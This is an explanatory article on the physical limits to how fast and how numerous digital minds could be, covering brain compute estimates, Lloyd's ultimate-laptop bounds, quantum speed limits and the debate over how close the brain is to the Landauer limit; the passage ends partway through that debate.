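# Physical limits on how fast and how large a digital mind could be

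## What speed and scale mean for a thinking machine

A digital mind is a computer system that does the kind of thinking a person does. Engineers might train it from data, as they do present AI models, or copy it from a particular brain. Physics limits how fast a digital mind as capable as a person could think, and how many copies of it could run at once, because a computer uses energy, gives off heat and takes up room, and signals take time to travel between its parts. The main question is whether these limits are slightly above the level of the human brain or far above it.

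Writers on this subject use two units of computing and often confuse them. An operation is one elementary step, such as flipping a bit from 0 to 1. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as a multiplication, and consists of many bit operations. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP a machine performs each second.

Interest in the ceiling comes mostly from arguments about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes the loop behind the fastest versions, in which AI speeds up AI research and the research yields more and faster systems, which speed it up again. In theory such growth can become hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself rises as the system grows and the curve reaches infinity in a finite time. Real systems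 meet frictions long before that, and their growth slows into an S-curve. If physics allowed only ten times the brain's performance, takeoff would stall almost as soon as it began, however good the software. If physics allows a factor of billions, something else has to stop it, such as money, chip factories, slow experiments or a shortage of ideas. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues that the ceiling is low because a superintelligence would need far more energy than civilisation can supply. But its argument is about present-day semiconductor chips, and the paper grants that superintelligence is possible in principle. Genewein and colleagues think a plateau near human level is unlikely, at least for large groups of AI systems working together.

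### Faster, more numerous or better

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could exceed a human. The wiki of the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, gives his definitions. A speed superintelligence thinks like an ordinary human mind, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book's chapter on these forms, compares them to a baker improving by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

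Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes Bostrom's simplest example of a fast mind, a brain emulation running on fast hardware. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, define an emulation as a model that matches a brain's behaviour by reproducing the brain's own internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. They contrast it with a language model trained on a person's diary, which may catch the writer's style but will most likely invent an answer if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it has none.

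A digital mind's speedup is how many times faster than a human it does the same thinking, measured by an outside clock. Subjective time is measured by the mind's own steps of thought, so a mind with a speedup of 1,000 goes through 1,000 subjective hours in one hour on the outside clock.

A fast mind differs from a large number of ordinary ones in the way a fast kitchen differs from many ordinary kitchens. Suppose a cake takes ten minutes to mix, forty to bake, thirty to cool and ten to ice. Each step must wait for the one before, so one cook needs ninety minutes. Ten cooks in ten kitchens make ten cakes in the same ninety minutes. Their throughput, the total work they finish per hour, is ten times higher, but their serial speed, the pace at which they can complete steps that each need the result of the last, is unchanged. Putting all ten cooks on one cake barely helps. If every step ran ten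 times faster, including baking and cooling, one cook could make a cake in nine minutes and ten cakes in ninety. If only the cook sped up, a cake would still take seventy-two minutes, because baking and cooling would take as long as before.

A thousand people at normal speed and one mind at a speedup of 1,000 both supply 1,000 hours of thought per clock hour. If a problem needs 1,000 hours of reasoning in sequence, the fast mind finishes in an hour, while the thousand people need about six weeks because only one of them can usefully work at a time. The fast mind can always match the group's throughput by taking jobs in turn, but the group can match the fast mind's speed only on work that splits into independent parts. *Superintelligence 5* draws nearly the same conclusion and adds that groups also have more communication overhead. It raises one possible exception, that people in a group bring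 different knowledge and approaches, but partly withdraws it because a single fast system could try varied approaches one after another.

People have long disagreed about how much a group gains from extra members. In the discussion below the same guide, one commenter reported that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, by his own count from four lists of discoveries. He blamed organisation, arguing that a field can absorb only so many new results, whoever produces them. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. An informal count cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters for a million digital researchers because better coordination could solve the first problem but would do little about the second.

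Digital minds would be easy to copy. A human expert takes decades to raise and train, whereas an AI system can run in a thousand places as soon as the computers are available, and Genewein and colleagues point out that the copies share the original's memory as well as its code. They add that extra computing can increase depth, meaning a longer or faster chain of steps, or breadth, meaning more work done in parallel. Their standard for artificial superintelligence combines the two. The system must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

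Quality is harder to define, and some readers doubt that it is a separate category. A person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any computer program, so *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, another page of the reading group's discussion, raises the question of whether a quality superintelligence is simply a much faster one. The idea has some merit in principle, but a program of 10^15 steps, at one step per second, would occupy the person for about 32 million years, and the person need not have understood any of it. In the summary of *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom holds that the three forms differ in direct reach, the tasks each is suited to now, but share the same indirect reach, since any of them could eventually build the others. The difference still matters for physical limits. Energy and signal delay limit speed and numbers directly, but they limit quality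 more loosely because nobody knows how many operations a better thought needs.

### The brain as a yardstick

The human brain uses about as much power as a dim light bulb. Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, puts it at about 20 watts for perception, memory, thought and movement together. Other estimates are lower; *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* gives 12 watts.

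The brain's parts are slow. Neurons signal by firing, which means sending a brief electrical pulse down a fibre called an axon. In *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016) measured how fast the quickest human neurons can fire. They used slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from 24 patients, most of whom had epilepsy. They stimulated 92 fast-spiking neurons with increasingly strong half-second currents until each neuron's pulses degraded. The top rate averaged 338 pulses per second over the half second, or 453 when calculated from only the shortest gap between two pulses. The fastest cell sustained about 640 pulses per second. These are maximum rates under artificial stimulation, whereas the average neuron in a working brain probably fires between once a second and once every ten seconds.

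Signals between neurons are also much slower than signals in electronics. Axons with a sheath of myelin, a fatty insulator, can conduct at up to 120 metres per second and bare ones at 0.5 to 10, according to *Preclinical Evidence for the Role of Botulinum Neurotoxin A*, a review of nerve injury. The commonly quoted figure of 100 metres per second therefore describes the fastest nerves in the body and is high for the brain. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* estimates that the longest fibres, about 15 centimetres, would need to conduct at about 30 metres per second to cross the cortex in five milliseconds, and that the thickest axons may just manage it. An electrical signal in a wire covers the same distance in about a nanosecond. Short fibres are far slower than the thickest axons, with a median of 2.7 metres per second, or about 15 milliseconds for a 4-centimetre link,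 according to *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons*. In *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026) stimulated and recorded inside the brains of 17 patients and also found that most connections were slow and a few were very fast.

At about three milliseconds per firing, whatever a person does in half a second has to fit into a chain of roughly 150 neuron firings, one after another, and probably fewer once signal travel time is counted. The brain compensates by running around 10^11 neurons in parallel. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's comparison that digital components run ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. These ratios between components do not give the speedup of a whole mind, because a chip does much less in one clock tick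 than a neuron does between two pulses.

### How much computing would match it

Most later work starts from the estimate in Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that he summarized in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

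Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be enough to match what brains can do, which may be more than the minimum. He compares the exercise to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. One can work out a number of bricks that would do the steel's job without learning the smallest number that would. His figure also doesn't estimate the computing power needed to emulate a particular person.

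The method he trusts most counts signals between cells. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another. If neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times per second, synapses carry a total of 10^13 to 10^15 pulses per second. If modeling the effect of each pulse takes 1 to 100 FLOP, this requires 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Computing when each neuron fires adds another 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, based on 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10^11 neurons. He guesses that learning fits in the same range and that the brain's other chemical and electrical signals add little because they are slower or less precise.

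His other methods take some part or property of the brain that engineers can compare with a machine, and scale up:

| Starting point | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Retina, on the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate (calculations per second) | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, on neural-network models of its output cells | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Visual cortex, against image-classifying networks | 10^13 to 3×10^17 |
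| Traffic between neurons, against supercomputers | 10^16 to 3×10^17 |

He also checks these numbers against the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit releases at a given temperature.

The range is so wide because neuroscientists do not know which details matter. The figure is higher if the exact timing of pulses carries information, or if each neuron does elaborate computing in its branches; one study that used a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron could suggest about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The figure is lower if many neurons duplicate one another's work, or if evolution, which had to fit the brain into a skull and could never redesign it from scratch, left large inefficiencies. Carlsmith finds the reasons for lower numbers stronger, but warns that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low figures.

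Six years later, the estimates still have not converged. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 as its convention, with about 10^15 bytes of memory, and gives the range in the literature as 10^15 to 10^17. A model-based calculation in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher range, about 9×10^16 to 2×10^18.

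The supercomputer Frontier performs about 1.7×10^18 FLOP/s. That is enough raw arithmetic for 1,700 human-level minds if each needs 10^15 FLOP/s, but only 17 if each needs 10^17. If a mind needs 10^21, Frontier could run only one, at one six-hundredth of human speed. Even within Carlsmith's preferred range, any estimate of how many minds fit in a data centre is uncertain by a factor of a hundred in each direction.

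Besides doing the arithmetic, a machine has to store the brain's connections and move data between its processors quickly enough to keep them busy. Zanichelli and colleagues report that for simulations of mammal brains, memory and the links between chips are now tighter constraints than processing power. Carlsmith recounts that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all the synapses in his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

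## One kilogram of matter computing at the quantum limit

The best-known limit on computing comes from Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). The paper calculates how fast a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could run, and how much information it could store, if it were constrained only by the laws of physics. Lloyd called this computer the ultimate laptop. For that mass and volume, the limits depend only on a few constants of nature, such as the speed of light and Planck's constant, so he did not have to guess at the technology. The ultimate laptop could perform about 5.4 × 10^50 bit operations (not FLOP) per second on about 10^31 bits.

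### Energy limits speed

To flip a bit, a computer has to move some physical object from one state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the first. Physicists call two such quantum states orthogonal. The more energy an object has, the faster it can change, and Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved how fast. Going from one state to an orthogonal one takes a time of at least

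t = πħ/2E

where E is the object's average energy above the lowest it could have, and ħ is Planck's constant h divided by 2π, about 10^-34 joule-seconds.

The proof takes a few lines. Any quantum state is a sum of components, each with a definite energy E_n and a weight p_n, with the weights summing to 1. Each component turns like the hand of a clock, at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap between the initial state and the state at time t is S(t) = Σ p_n e^(−iE_n t/ħ), which starts at 1 and equals zero when the two states are orthogonal. Margolus and Levitin apply the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for all x ≥ 0, to each component and add up the results, weighted by p_n. This gives Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π) Im S, where E is the average energy and Re S and Im S are the real and imaginary parts of S. When S is zero, both parts are zero, so 2Et/πħ must be at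 least 1 and t must be at least πħ/2E.

Physicists already had a similar formula based on the spread of an object's energy rather than its average. Because a state can have an enormous spread even when its average energy is small, that formula seemed to allow arbitrarily fast flips at a small average energy. The new theorem, which uses the average, ruled this out.

An equal superposition of states with energies 0 and 2E reaches the limit exactly, alternating between two orthogonal states. A real computation usually has to pass through a long series of new states, and Margolus and Levitin found that the maximum rate for this is half as high. Each additional joule therefore allows at most about 3 × 10^33 more operations per second.

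Lloyd used the faster rate, at which a logic gate (a device that performs one elementary operation at a time) with energy E can perform up to 2E/πħ operations per second. Each gate's rate is proportional to its energy, so the combined rate of all the gates in a computer depends only on their total energy. The most energy a kilogram of matter can supply is mc², about 9 × 10^16 joules, roughly what a large nuclear power station generates in three years. With that energy, the limit is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, or half that at the rate for long sequences.

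Dividing the energy among more gates therefore does not raise the total number of operations per second. Each of a thousand gates has a thousandth of the energy and runs at a thousandth of the speed, so together they do as much as a single gate with all the energy. A designer can choose a few very fast gates or many slow ones, but the same energy limits both serial speed and throughput.

Lloyd's limit is close to one that Hans Bremermann (1962) conjectured in *From Self-Organizing Systems-1962*. Bremermann proposed that no system, living or artificial, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass, where processing means sending bits along channels inside the machine. He derived a rate of about mc²/h from the uncertainty relation between energy and time, then compared it with Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a communication channel. The two agree only if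 signal and noise are equally strong, so he had to assume that quantum mechanics supplies the noise. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty relation and, as Lloyd reports, had overlooked that several states can have the same energy. Margolus and Levitin add that a limit on sending bits is not a limit on how often a system can change state. Lloyd's limit is 4mc²/h, about four times Bremermann's rate, so the dispute was more about Bremermann's reasoning than the size of his number.

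### Entropy limits memory

A machine that can be in W distinguishable states can store log₂ W bits. Its thermodynamic entropy is S = k_B ln W, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, so its memory in bits is S/(k_B ln 2). The maximum memory of a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre therefore depends on the maximum entropy a kilogram can have in that volume.

Calculating exactly how many bits the kilogram could store would require a complete theory of particles and gravity. Lloyd estimated the number by assuming the whole kilogram had turned into light. Light with an energy E of 9 × 10^16 joules in a litre has a temperature T of about 590 million kelvin. Its entropy is 4E/3T, about 2 × 10^8 joules per kelvin, which corresponds to 2.1 × 10^31 bits. Including other kinds of particle changes the estimate little, since even ten thousand times as many kinds would raise it only tenfold.

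Under the Bekenstein bound, a more general limit, anything with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R has an entropy of at most 2πk_B RE/ħc. For a kilogram in a litre, the bound is about 10^42 bits, tens of billions of times Lloyd's figure for hot light. A system reaches the bound only if its energy collapses into a black hole.

### Shrinking the laptop to a black hole

The laptop's speed divided by its memory gives about 2.5 × 10^19 flips per second for each bit. Light takes about 3 × 10^-10 seconds to cross the laptop's ten centimetres, and in that time each bit can flip nearly ten billion times. The parts of the laptop therefore have to work almost independently, because a computation that needed data from the far side at every step would lose nearly all of its speed.

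Compressing the machine shortens the time signals take to cross it. The energy and the total number of operations per second stay the same, but a smaller volume has less entropy and therefore fewer bits, so each bit flips faster. Compression reaches its limit when the kilogram becomes a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, far smaller than a proton. It then has 3.8 × 10^16 bits, each flipping once every 7 × 10^-35 seconds. A signal takes about a fifth of that time to travel around the hole, so every bit can communicate with every other during a single operation, which Lloyd calls fully serial computation.

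In principle, one could use a black hole as a computer by encoding a problem in the matter that forms it and reading the answer from the Hawking radiation it emits as it loses mass. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after at most 10^32 operations. The scheme works only if the radiation preserves the information that went into the hole. Many physicists now believe it does, but the question remains unsettled without a full theory of quantum gravity.

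Lloyd later became more doubtful. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, point out that a computer has to put the randomness from its errors somewhere. Over its life a black hole performs vastly more operations than it has bits, so this randomness would fill its memory unless errors were extremely rare. For a one-kilogram black hole, their formula allows about one error in 10^15 operations. Reading the answer looks just as hard. The radiation is useless on its own until half the hole's life has passed, and unscrambling it may be as hard as breaking a strong cipher. They conclude that programming a black hole may be physically intractable.

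### What stands in the way

The one-litre version has no event horizon, but it is hardly more practical. All of its mass has to become energy, and Lloyd compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion "or a little piece of the Big Bang". Nobody knows how to hold it together, let alone make it run a program. The nearest existing example he offers is a collision between heavy nuclei in a particle accelerator, which computes only its own behaviour. He treats it as a computation of about 10,000 operations on 10,000 bits, completed in 10^-25 seconds.

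Even with perfect control, the laptop would have to correct errors. A computer can in principle run without giving off heat, but correcting an error means erasing it, which releases heat. The laptop can get rid of errors only through its surface, and Lloyd calculated how many bits per second radiation at the machine's own temperature could carry away. He found that the laptop would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. At that error rate it would need 4 × 10^26 watts of power, slightly more than the Sun's output, and would have to give off the same amount as heat. Lloyd took this as a reason to run the laptop well below its maximum speed.

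Lloyd wrote that "there is no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained", and thought the black hole would probably be extremely difficult or impossible to build. But he also warned against dismissing the limits, because small quantum computers already reached them in one narrow sense. A nuclear spin in a magnetic field flips as fast as the theorem allows for the energy that acts on it. Such a machine is slow because nearly all of its energy stays locked in its mass. An ordinary laptop has the same handicap, and also uses billions of electrons where one particle might do. Lloyd put the gap between the computers of his day and the ultimate laptop at forty orders of magnitude. Closing it would take 250 years under Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every two years or so, and he thought it highly unlikely that the trend would last that long. Yongqiang Xue and Mark Ratner, in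 *Molecular Electronics*, repeat the estimate and call it inconceivable that present technology could control a computer at the ultimate laptop's temperature.

### Matter that stays matter

Lloyd's more modest machine leaves the kilogram as ordinary matter and stores one bit on each of its roughly 10^25 atomic nuclei. The bits interact through electric and magnetic forces, which limits each bit to about 10^15 operations per second and the whole machine to about 10^40. Lloyd also showed that two charged particles that compute by pushing on each other take about 200 times as long per operation as light takes to travel between them, whatever the distance. At the spacing of atoms in a solid, that is a few times 10^-16 seconds, which is where the 10^15 comes from.

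The theorem gives nearly the same rate for a single switch that uses one electronvolt, 1.6 × 10^-19 joules. This is about the energy that holds two atoms together in a molecule, so it is a natural scale for a switch made of a few atoms, which would need no exotic physics. The switch's maximum rate, 2E/πħ, is about 10^15 flips per second. Today's chips run at a few billion cycles per second, and the fastest human neurons fire a few hundred times per second. At its maximum rate, the switch would be several hundred thousand times faster than a chip and about three trillion times faster than a neuron.

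Chips use far more energy per operation than the theorem requires at their speed. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a modern transistor loses about 10^-16 joules, or about 600 electronvolts, per operation. With that much energy, the theorem would permit 6 × 10^17 operations per second. Chips run about a hundred million times slower because every gate has to move many electrons. Heat would also limit the one-electronvolt switch more than the theorem does. The theorem requires the energy to be present during a flip, but the switch need not lose it. If each switch lost that energy on every flip, a chip with a billion of them would give off 160 kilowatts.

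Reading the memory in sequence would also be slow. At 10^12 bits per second, one pass through 10^23 bits would take more than 3,000 years, so even this machine would need a huge number of parallel channels.

### The totals in human brains

Comparing these machines with brains requires an assumption about how many bit operations make one FLOP. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes about 1,000 one-bit products (32 × 32), plus several steps per product to add them up, so 10^4 bit operations per FLOP is a cautious round figure. The ultimate laptop then performs 5 × 10^46 FLOP/s. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, this equals 5 × 10^31 brains, or several thousand billion billion times the present human population. If a brain needs 10^21 FLOP/s, the highest figure Carlsmith considers at all likely, the laptop still equals 5 × 10^25 brains.

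Memory gives much smaller numbers. The table allows each mind 10^15 bytes.

| One kilogram as | Operations per second | Bits | Brains matched in speed | Minds that fit in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light filling a litre | 5 × 10^50 | 2 × 10^31 | 5 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^15 |
| A black hole | 5 × 10^50 | 4 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^31 | 5 |
| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | 10^40 | 10^25 | 10^21 | 10^9 |

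A one-kilogram black hole would have enough memory to hold about five human minds. If it could be programmed, those minds could together do about 300,000 years of thinking in the 10^-19 seconds that the black hole exists.

Signals take time to cross each mind, as well as the whole machine, and this limits how much faster than a human the mind can run. Dividing the fourth column by the fifth ignores this limit. For the litre of light, it would give 3 × 10^15 minds, each running about 2 × 10^16 times faster than a human. Each of these minds would be a little under a thousandth of a millimetre wide. Light would cross it in 2 × 10^-15 seconds, while a signal takes about five milliseconds to cross the human cortex. If the mind exchanges signals across its full width as often per thought as a brain does, it can run at most about two trillion times faster than a human. A brain-like design could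 therefore use only roughly one in ten thousand of the laptop's operations.

Such a speedup is still so large that the ceiling hardly constrains any forecast. In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay for the investment firm Sequoia, the physicist Dan Roberts considers a limit on size. If engineers kept adding servers to a data centre, its mass would grow in proportion to their number but its radius only with the cube root, and at roughly 10^37 servers it would collapse into a black hole. Roberts thinks limits like this matter to people who picture AI as an infinitely powerful god, but probably not to people who picture it as a technology. That seems right for the ultimate laptop, which rules out unbounded computing but very little else that anyone has proposed. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) examines how power, cooling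 and bandwidth in actual facilities could limit runaway improvement. Those limits will bind far sooner.

### Disputes about the bounds

The Margolus–Levitin theorem is undisputed, but there is disagreement over whether one step of computing requires a move to an orthogonal state. In *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation*, Michael Frank suggested going further than Lloyd and treating energy as exactly the rate at which a physical system computes. Jordan (2017) found a counterexample in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*.

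Jordan's machine tracks its progress with a clock, a row of quantum bits in which the position of a single 1 records how many steps are complete. The 1 starts as a wave spread over about as many positions as the program has steps, and each position is paired with the matching stage of the computation. The wave travels along the row, with idle steps at both ends so that it starts before the program begins and finishes after the program ends. The steps stay in the right order, but no step happens at a definite time. The machine passes through only about three orthogonal states however long the program is, so the number of steps per unit of energy can grow without limit.

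Other results also support Jordan's conclusion that energy alone does not determine how fast a computer can run. The 2017 review *Quantum speed limits* accepts this conclusion. *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (Sinitsyn, 2017) gives a simple example in which one quantum bit solves a problem faster than classical hardware could, by using states that are not orthogonal. *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* (2026) reports that in one kind of quantum search, the machine moves to a nearly orthogonal state only once during the computation, so the theorem sets no strict limit on the search.

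Jordan's objection undermines the usual argument for a ceiling on computing speed, but he thought it unlikely that speed is unlimited. He suggested that a limit returns if bits have a maximum density and signals have a maximum speed, because an operation on two neighbouring bits must last at least as long as a signal takes to pass between them. This rule changes the ceilings for Lloyd's machines fairly little. In the litre of light, with its 2 × 10^31 bits, neighbours are about 4 × 10^-12 metres apart, which gives a ceiling of about 2 × 10^51 operations per second, only three times Lloyd's. For ordinary matter the ceiling rises more, from 10^40 to somewhat under 10^43. It is unknown whether Jordan's design would work despite noise and imperfect parts.

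Other work shows that the limit is hard to reach. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that can run at exactly the permitted speed. The list excludes any system whose state has some randomness spread over all its possible levels, as anything warm does. Woods (2024), in *Quantum Frequential Computing*, found that if the parts controlling a machine's gates behave classically, the rate of operations grows only with the square root of the power, so four times the power gives twice the speed. Growth in proportion to power, as in Lloyd's formula, requires control by specially prepared quantum states. Under the square-root rule, dividing the energy among more gates increases the total rate instead of leaving it unchanged. A hundred machines sharing the power of one would together perform ten times as many operations per second, which favours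 many slow processors over a few fast ones.

Relativity could give a user more computing time. The user could leave a computer at home, travel at close to the speed of light, and return a day older after the machine had run for a century. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (Borsten and Kim, 2026) shows that quantum effects limit this gain, although some solutions of Einstein's equations appear to give the computer infinite time. An accelerating traveller feels empty space as warm, and hotter as the acceleration increases, so the temperature the traveller can survive limits the time gained. The formula has the same form as the Bekenstein bound, with time in place of size. The limit is generous, since a traveller who could survive room temperature could in theory multiply the time gained by e (about 2.7) some 10^14 times in each second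 of the journey. The paper leaves out travellers made purely of information, who could cross space as a signal and experience no time. A digital mind could also avoid experiencing the wait by staying at home and pausing until the answer was ready.

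## The human brain compared with the minimum heat of computation

Lloyd's speed limit would let a kilogram of matter do the computing of about 5 × 10^31 brains, but heat limits real machines to far less. The minimum heat a computation must release is a more useful limit, and it is usually the one writers on AI mean when they ask how close the brain is to the limits of physics. Some estimate that the brain releases half a million times the minimum, while others put it within a factor of ten or so. In 2023 the two sides argued publicly over whether the brain's distance from this limit rules out a sudden AI takeoff.

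### Why erasing a bit releases heat

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must release heat whenever it erases information. Erasing a bit means resetting it to 0, whatever it held before. Before the reset the bit could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one, so its entropy falls from k ln 2 to zero, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy never decreases, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2 of entropy.

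The price of this depends on temperature. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, describes temperature as the exchange rate between energy and entropy, meaning the energy it takes to push one more unit of entropy into something. Pushing k ln 2 of entropy into surroundings at temperature T therefore takes at least

E = kT ln 2

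of energy, which ends up there as heat. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this Landauer limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, or 0.0185 electronvolts. Running the computer colder does not help much. Each erasure becomes cheaper, but a refrigerator then has to pump the heat up to room temperature, and the work this takes cancels the saving.

Ordinary logic erases information all the time. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, so a gate that keeps only its output erases the information about which pair it received.

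The heat from a single erasure is so small that nobody measured it for half a century. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, *Physics World*, 2012) reported the first measurement. The experimenters used a laser to make two neighbouring traps for a tiny bead, whose position represented the bit, and tracked the bead as it moved from one trap to the other.

### How far the brain is from the limit

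The brain's 20 watts could power about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second at 3 × 10^-21 joules each. Riedel is confident that the brain cannot exceed this rate. He also thinks it very unlikely that a computer would need more than one FLOP to do what the brain does with one erasure, so about 10^22 FLOP/s should be enough to match the brain's abilities. He expects the real requirement to be far lower, because most activity in brain cells, such as repair and upkeep, produces entropy without computing anything.

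At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain does 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. At the Landauer limit, a joule is enough for 3.4 × 10^20 erasures, so the maximum number of FLOP per joule depends on how many bits a computer must erase for each FLOP. In principle, it must erase only the information it discards. Adding two n-bit numbers and discarding the inputs requires about n erasures, because 2n bits go in and about n come out. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and discarding the inputs requires at most 16. Assuming a round figure of ten erasures per FLOP, the limit is about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, or 670,000 times the brain's efficiency.

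Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, reached nearly the same number, estimating that the brain uses about 500,000 times as much energy for its computing as thermodynamics requires. He attributed the excess to the thousands of ions that a brain has to pump in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre before the fibre can fire again. He contrasted the brain with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, which may be close to 100% efficient but has had more than 1.5 billion years to evolve.

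The agreement between the two figures is partly luck. The gap shrinks to a factor of under 7,000 if the brain does the equivalent of 10^17 FLOP/s, and grows to 67 million if it does 10^13. The choice of ten erasures per FLOP matters just as much, and most of the dispute was about that choice.

### Cannell's case that the brain is close

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has long studied brains, deep learning and graphics chips, thinks Yudkowsky is wrong by nearly all of those six orders of magnitude. He places the brain near the Pareto frontier for practical 10-watt computers, where a design can't improve in one respect, such as energy, without getting worse in another, such as size or speed. He makes this claim in his summary for *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a 2023 contest on the forum LessWrong. His estimate of the minimum has three parts.

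Reliable bits take more energy. Heat constantly jostles the parts of a computer, so a bit needs an energy barrier between its 0 and its 1. The chance that a random jolt pushes the bit over a barrier of energy E is about e^(−E/kT). If E is only kT ln 2, that chance is one half, and the bit's value is effectively random. At 0.1 electronvolts the chance is one or two per cent, and at 1 electronvolt it is about one in 10^17. Cannell therefore assumes about 1 electronvolt for each reliable bit operation, roughly fifty times the Landauer limit.

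Synapses also do more than flip a bit. When a pulse arrives, a synapse passes on a signal in proportion to its own strength, which Cannell treats as multiplying the incoming signal by a stored number. The brain represents the result in analog form, as the number of charged particles that cross a membrane. A random count of N particles varies by about √N, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as many particles. Eight bits take 2^16, or about 65,000, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. He estimates that one multiplication takes about 10^-15 joules, or 6,000 electronvolts.

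Sending signals along the brain's wiring also uses energy. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which copies its neighbour's bit and erases its own previous one. In this model, a wire loses up to 1 electronvolt per bit per nanometre. He estimates that the brain has a billion metres of wiring carrying about ten bits per second, which would take around a watt. The synapses add between 0.1 and 1 watt, so the brain's actual power use, which he puts at ten watts, is within about a factor of ten of the minimum.

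The table shows how the brain's shortfall depends on the heat attributed to one multiplication. The calculations assume throughout that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, that each FLOP is an 8-bit multiplication, and that an ordinary digital circuit needs about 500 bit operations per multiplication.

| Heat charged to one multiplication | Equivalent in erasures | Brain's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
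| Only the discarded numbers, at the Landauer limit | 10 | 670,000 times |
| One erasure at every bit operation, at the Landauer limit | 500 | 13,000 times |
| The same operations at 1 electronvolt each | 27,000 | 250 times |
| Cannell's analog synapse | 340,000 | 20 times |

The first row is a stricter test than it looks, because a circuit that erases only ten bits per multiplication has to get through hundreds of intermediate steps without erasing anything, which no ordinary chip does. Cannell makes this point in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, where he calculates that a brain a million times more efficient would use only about 1 electronvolt per synaptic operation. He argues that no conventional computer could do a synapse's work with so little energy. He concludes that Yudkowsky either is mistaken or has in mind an exotic machine that avoids erasing bits, in which case the two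 of them agree about ordinary hardware.

### Whether a reliable bit must cost more

DaemonicSigil replied to Cannell in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. On reliability, the reply distinguishes the energy that holds a bit in place from the energy lost when the bit is erased. It argues that a computer needs a high energy barrier while it is using the bit, but a careful design can recover most of that energy afterwards. Only kT ln 2 has to become heat, however reliable the bit was. Cannell answered that Landauer's own analysis and later engineering papers all give much higher energies for practical switches.

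DaemonicSigil then ran a simulation in *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*. In Landauer's standard model, a particle sits in one of two wells separated by a barrier. Erasing the bit means raising the well that stands for 1 until any particle in it spills over the barrier into the other well. Nearly all the energy used to lift the particle is lost, which came to about 20 kT in the simulation.

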